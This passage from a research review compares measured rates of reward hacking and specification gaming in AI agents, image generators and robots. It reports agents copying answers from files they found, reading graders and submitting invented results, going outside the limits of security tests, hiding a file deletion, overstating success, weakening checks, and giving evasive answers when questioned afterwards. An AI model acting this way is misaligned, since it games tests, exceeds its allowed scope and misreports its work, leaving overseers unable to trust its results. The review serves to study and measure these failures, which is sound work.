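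A useful further experiment would train both groups again on a new task whose reward has a different flaw. If the group that had hacked before found the new exploit sooner than the other group, it would have learned something about exploiting rewards in general. The same test would work for image generators. Researchers could train one copy on a scorer that favours strong colour and another on a scorer without that bias, then train both on a scorer that favours oversized text. If the first copy merely kept using strong colours on new prompts, that would show only that it had kept a style, not that it had learned to exploit rewards in general.

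It's hard to predict whether reward hacking would carry over from one setting to another in robots. A language model can read a description of a test and write out a plan to cheat on it. Many robot policies turn images into movements without any written reasoning, so a habit seems more likely to carry over than a strategy. Vision-language-action models may be different because they also take in language, which makes them the natural models to test first.

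## Rates measured in released and deployed systems

In most experiments so far, researchers chose a faulty reward and trained a policy on it. People who test a released model usually have neither its training reward nor its earlier versions. They give it a task with a loophole and count how often it uses the loophole.

Released and deployed models are tested after training, so they earn no reward during the test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) therefore separates reward hacking in training from *deployment-time specification gaming*, in which a finished model exploits a flaw in its task or in how its work will be scored. Training may have taught the model this behavior, but a test of the finished model alone can't show where the behavior came from.

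### Shortcuts in ordinary computer work

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models as agents that could run commands and edit files. The tasks resembled everyday data and programming work, and the prompt didn't mention cheating. Thaman says the set-up had no planted exploits. It kept grading files close to the agent's own files, as some public benchmarks do.

In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps without a shortcut. OpenAI's o3 listed the folder, found a file that already contained the answers, and copied them in two steps. In another task, the agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions, found that the checker never opened the trained model, and submitted invented figures with an empty model file.

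The table shows, for six of the models, the share of runs with an exploit. The harder versions had more data, tighter limits and misleading extra files, but the same loopholes.

| Model | Standard tasks (%) | Harder versions (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9 | 22.3 |

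All 13 models exploited the harder versions of the tasks more often than the standard ones. A typical honest solution took 23 steps on the harder versions and 12 on the standard ones, which suggests that models take shortcuts more often when the proper work is longer. Some of the small increases could be due to chance, but an increase in all 13 models is unlikely to be. A developer who measured a rate of zero on easy tasks should not expect zero on difficult ones.

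The two DeepSeek models started from the same pretrained network. V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's used reinforcement learning. The gap between V3's rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero's 13.9% fits the view that reinforcement learning teaches models to exploit checkers. But Thaman calls the comparison observational, because the models differed in all of their training after pretraining.

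The gap between the two models is too large to be chance, with 95% intervals of 0.1% to 2.6% and 10.0% to 18.5%. Thaman's V3 rates of 0.4% to 0.8% on each of four families of tasks are harder to accept. Each model completed 60 separately scored steps per family, plus 35 longer chains of tasks in total, so even one exploit would put a family above 1%.

The result for long chains is also weaker than it looks. Exploits became more common once a chain reached five steps, and Thaman points out that the fifth step is the first one the agent can't check for itself. But the average rate at that length was 8.1%, which is only about five of the 65 chains tested (five per model).

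Thaman then moved the grading files out of reach and made the checks stricter. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% and 82.8%). The models were the same in both conditions, so a published hacking rate depends on both the model and how well the testers protected their grader.

### Tasks outside programming

A model that exploits a badly protected folder might still behave well in other work, so Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings, five of which involve no programming. In one, a customer service agent has to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers count it as gaming if the agent omits the link more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In another, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale.

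Every model tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In the customer service setting, a negative difference between angry and friendly customers counts as zero, so a model that treats both groups the same can still get a small positive rate by chance.

The rate of reward hacking rose after reinforcement learning in all four pairs of open models compared, by between 32% and 170%. On average, it roughly quadrupled in the programming settings but rose by only 43% in the others. The rise may have been larger in programming because much of the training used programming tasks. Greater skill explains part of the increase, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

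This study also compares DeepSeek-V3 with a related model trained by reinforcement learning, in this case R1. R1's rate was 56% higher than V3's, whereas in Thaman's comparison R1-Zero's rate was 23 times V3's. R1 and R1-Zero were trained differently, but the tests also differ a great deal. Both studies support the claim that reinforcement learning raises the rate, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much.

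Telling models to skip any task they couldn't do reduced the rate at which they invented a summary of a missing article to 7% for Grok and below 3% for the others. A similar instruction worked less well on programming problems with a faulty test. Instructions not to use a particular exploit also lowered most rates, but a developer can write them only after finding the exploit.

### Public trackers and government tests

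The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a model has to break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts any attempt to go outside those limits as cheating, whether or not it succeeds. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models AISI tested cheated.

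Another AI system read the transcripts and flagged the attempts. AISI treats the results as lower bounds because that system may miss some attempts. In one test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to complete, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

Asking the models about the attempts afterwards was not a reliable check. The models didn't consistently admit to them, and described them as wrong less than half the time. AISI says some of these answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules rather than lying.

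The widest range of rates comes from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, launched in December. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes its reward hacking test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant:

| Model | Reward hacking rate (%) |
|---|---:|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 each |
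| Gemini 4 models | 8.0 to 19.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, gives the same lowest and highest figures. Gray Swan's announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for five low-scoring models and doesn't list GPT-6.2 Astra among them, so the two accounts probably use different versions of the results.

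The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If all 25 scenarios count equally, one scenario that a model exploits every time adds 4 points to its rate, which is nearly the whole rate of the two Claude models at 4.1%.

Rates vary widely among models from the same company. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, and Claude Opus 5 hacked more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A rate measured on one version may therefore be a poor predictor of the next version's rate.

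The tracker also uses a broad definition. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished the task without reporting the deletion. This freed up space at the expense of what the user wanted, so it fits the usual definition of reward hacking. But the agent might have been careless rather than exploiting anything.

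Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it would be useful for a group with no such customers to repeat the tests.

### Evidence from ordinary use

In ordinary use, people rarely give a model a task with a loophole that someone is monitoring. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarises a study in which the research group Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and nearly 2% of sessions contained a severe case.

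An agent may win the user's approval by saying it has finished a job when it hasn't, much as a flattering answer can win approval without being useful. These sessions are closer to normal use than any of the benchmarks, but a transcript often doesn't show whether the agent was exploiting the user's trust or wrongly believed its code worked.

Flattery has also reached many ordinary users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, days after releasing it because it agreed with users and praised them too readily. OpenAI later explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

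This is unusually good evidence of what caused a problem in a released product, because the developer described the change in reward. It is also consistent with Shapira and colleagues' suspicion that flattery gets worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer. But a rate can't be calculated from one incident. Other models were sycophantic too. Before GPT-5 was released, Anthropic tested its own and OpenAI's models in simulated conversations, and every model except o3 showed some degree of sycophancy.

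Attempts to cheat on a test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

### Why the rates cannot be combined

It would be convenient to average these results into a single rate for language models. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies of language model evaluation and safety and decided against pooling, because the tasks, judges and assumptions about attackers were too different. The same problem affects the rates here:

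| Source | Task | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Thaman | Data and programming work | Any recorded exploit, even in a run with the right answer | 0% to 13.9% |
| AISI | Breaking into simulated systems | Any attempt to go outside the limits | Above 0% for every model |
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios for agents | Fooling the scorer, defeating the purpose of the task or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% |
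| Cursor | Repairing real software | Looking up a known solution, as a share of successes | 63% (one model) |

The last row comes from the software company Cursor, whose study Rogero also summarises. Cursor had an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks. The 63% is a share of successful attempts only. If half of all attempts had succeeded and the failed ones contained no look-ups, the share of all attempts with look-ups would be about 32%.

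The rules for judging can also give opposite verdicts on the same behaviour. Suppose an agent comes across a file of answers and reads it, but then solves the task without using them. Thaman's monitor would flag the run because it counts any reading of the grading files. AISI would count it only if the file was outside the limits of the task. A hidden test would pass the run because the answer is correct.

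The US standards agency NIST has used a narrower rule, counting cases in which an agent solved a security challenge by finding the solution online. Across 40 challenges, its researchers found three such cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the other models. This count excludes agents that searched for a solution but didn't find one, which AISI's rule could include. The number of attempts also varied between models, so the counts can't be compared directly even within this study.

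*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking on the same programming tasks: hidden tests, a language model judge, and a check for edits to the test files. The language model judge was very effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added little. Such a judge is therefore a reasonable common method for coding, but different studies are most likely to disagree on the unclear cases.

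An early comparison from June 2025, *quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in llms*, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that small changes in the prompt's wording greatly affected the results.

These differences may explain why researchers disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero, Cursor found that more capable models cheat more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models tests that a program can pass only by cheating, also found more cheating in more capable models, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, a test with longer programming tasks, found less hacking in more capable models, and AISI found no clear trend. A more capable model can find more exploits but needs them less often, so the trend could depend on whether the tasks are hard for it.

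Comparisons within one study are more trustworthy than the rates themselves, because the task, the grader and the judging rule stay the same except where the study deliberately varies one of them. The most useful results are therefore the differences between standard and harder tasks, between open and protected graders, and between models before and after reinforcement learning.

### Image generators, vision systems and robots

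All of these tests measure what a model does with text, code or commands. Several of the models can also process pictures, but none of the tests checks whether an answer about a picture is based on the picture. Gray Swan's announcement names no benchmark for image generators or robots. We therefore can't determine from these rates whether language models hack more than other systems, and the shortage of figures for those systems isn't evidence that they are safer.

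A comparable rate is harder to produce partly because systems are often no longer scored after training. A coding agent has new tests to pass in almost every job, and evaluators can observe whether it exploits them. A deployed image generator usually has no score to exploit, so evaluators can't count how often it does so. If training on a preference score taught it to over-saturate its pictures, it will keep doing so for users as a fixed style.

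A tester could count over-saturated pictures instead, but would then have to work out the cause. The generator may have learned strong colours from its original training pictures, or the developer may have wanted them. When a coding agent rewrites a test, the record of its actions shows the exploit directly, but a picture contains no such record, so the tester needs to know the training reward and have a copy of the generator from before it was trained on that reward.

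Where a developer publishes versions of an image generator from before and after reward training, researchers could use the paired design of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. They would give both versions the same prompts and ask people to rate the pictures for realism, colour and missing content. Hong and colleagues made a similar comparison, but they trained the generators themselves, so their results don't show how common reward hacking is in products.

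In computer vision, the nearest example is a 2018 chest X-ray study described by Rogero. Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases. The networks did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals. Rogero calls this reward hacking, but it is closer to shortcut learning, because the networks learned from labelled scans rather than from a reward.

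The X-ray study still shows that testing a system somewhere new can uncover such faults after training. But a drop in accuracy at a new hospital doesn't establish that a faulty reward caused it, because different scanners or patients could have the same effect.

Rates are also harder to measure in robots, because someone has to reset a physical robot after each attempt, whereas a laboratory can run thousands of coding tasks overnight. If a robot handled the wrong object in 1% of attempts, a test of 120 trials, as in the drawer experiment, would have about a 30% chance of missing the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require roughly 300 trials.

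Developers also choose which robots to deploy. A company that noticed its robot opening the wrong drawer in a quarter of attempts, as some of the trained policies did, would presumably fix the policy or hold it back. This would lower the rate of such faults among robots in use, so a low rate does not show that the reward was sound. The faults most likely to remain in deployed robots are rare ones and those that appear only in homes or warehouses unlike the test site.

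A company with many robots in service could avoid the cost of separate trials by recording each instruction and the object the robot then moved. Its staff could check a random sample of the recordings and publish the share of wrong-object failures. To connect those failures to the reward, they would also need the failure rate for the same policy before reward training. In the drawer experiment, the policy sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before that training, and a company that measured only the finished robot would count such failures as reward hacking too.
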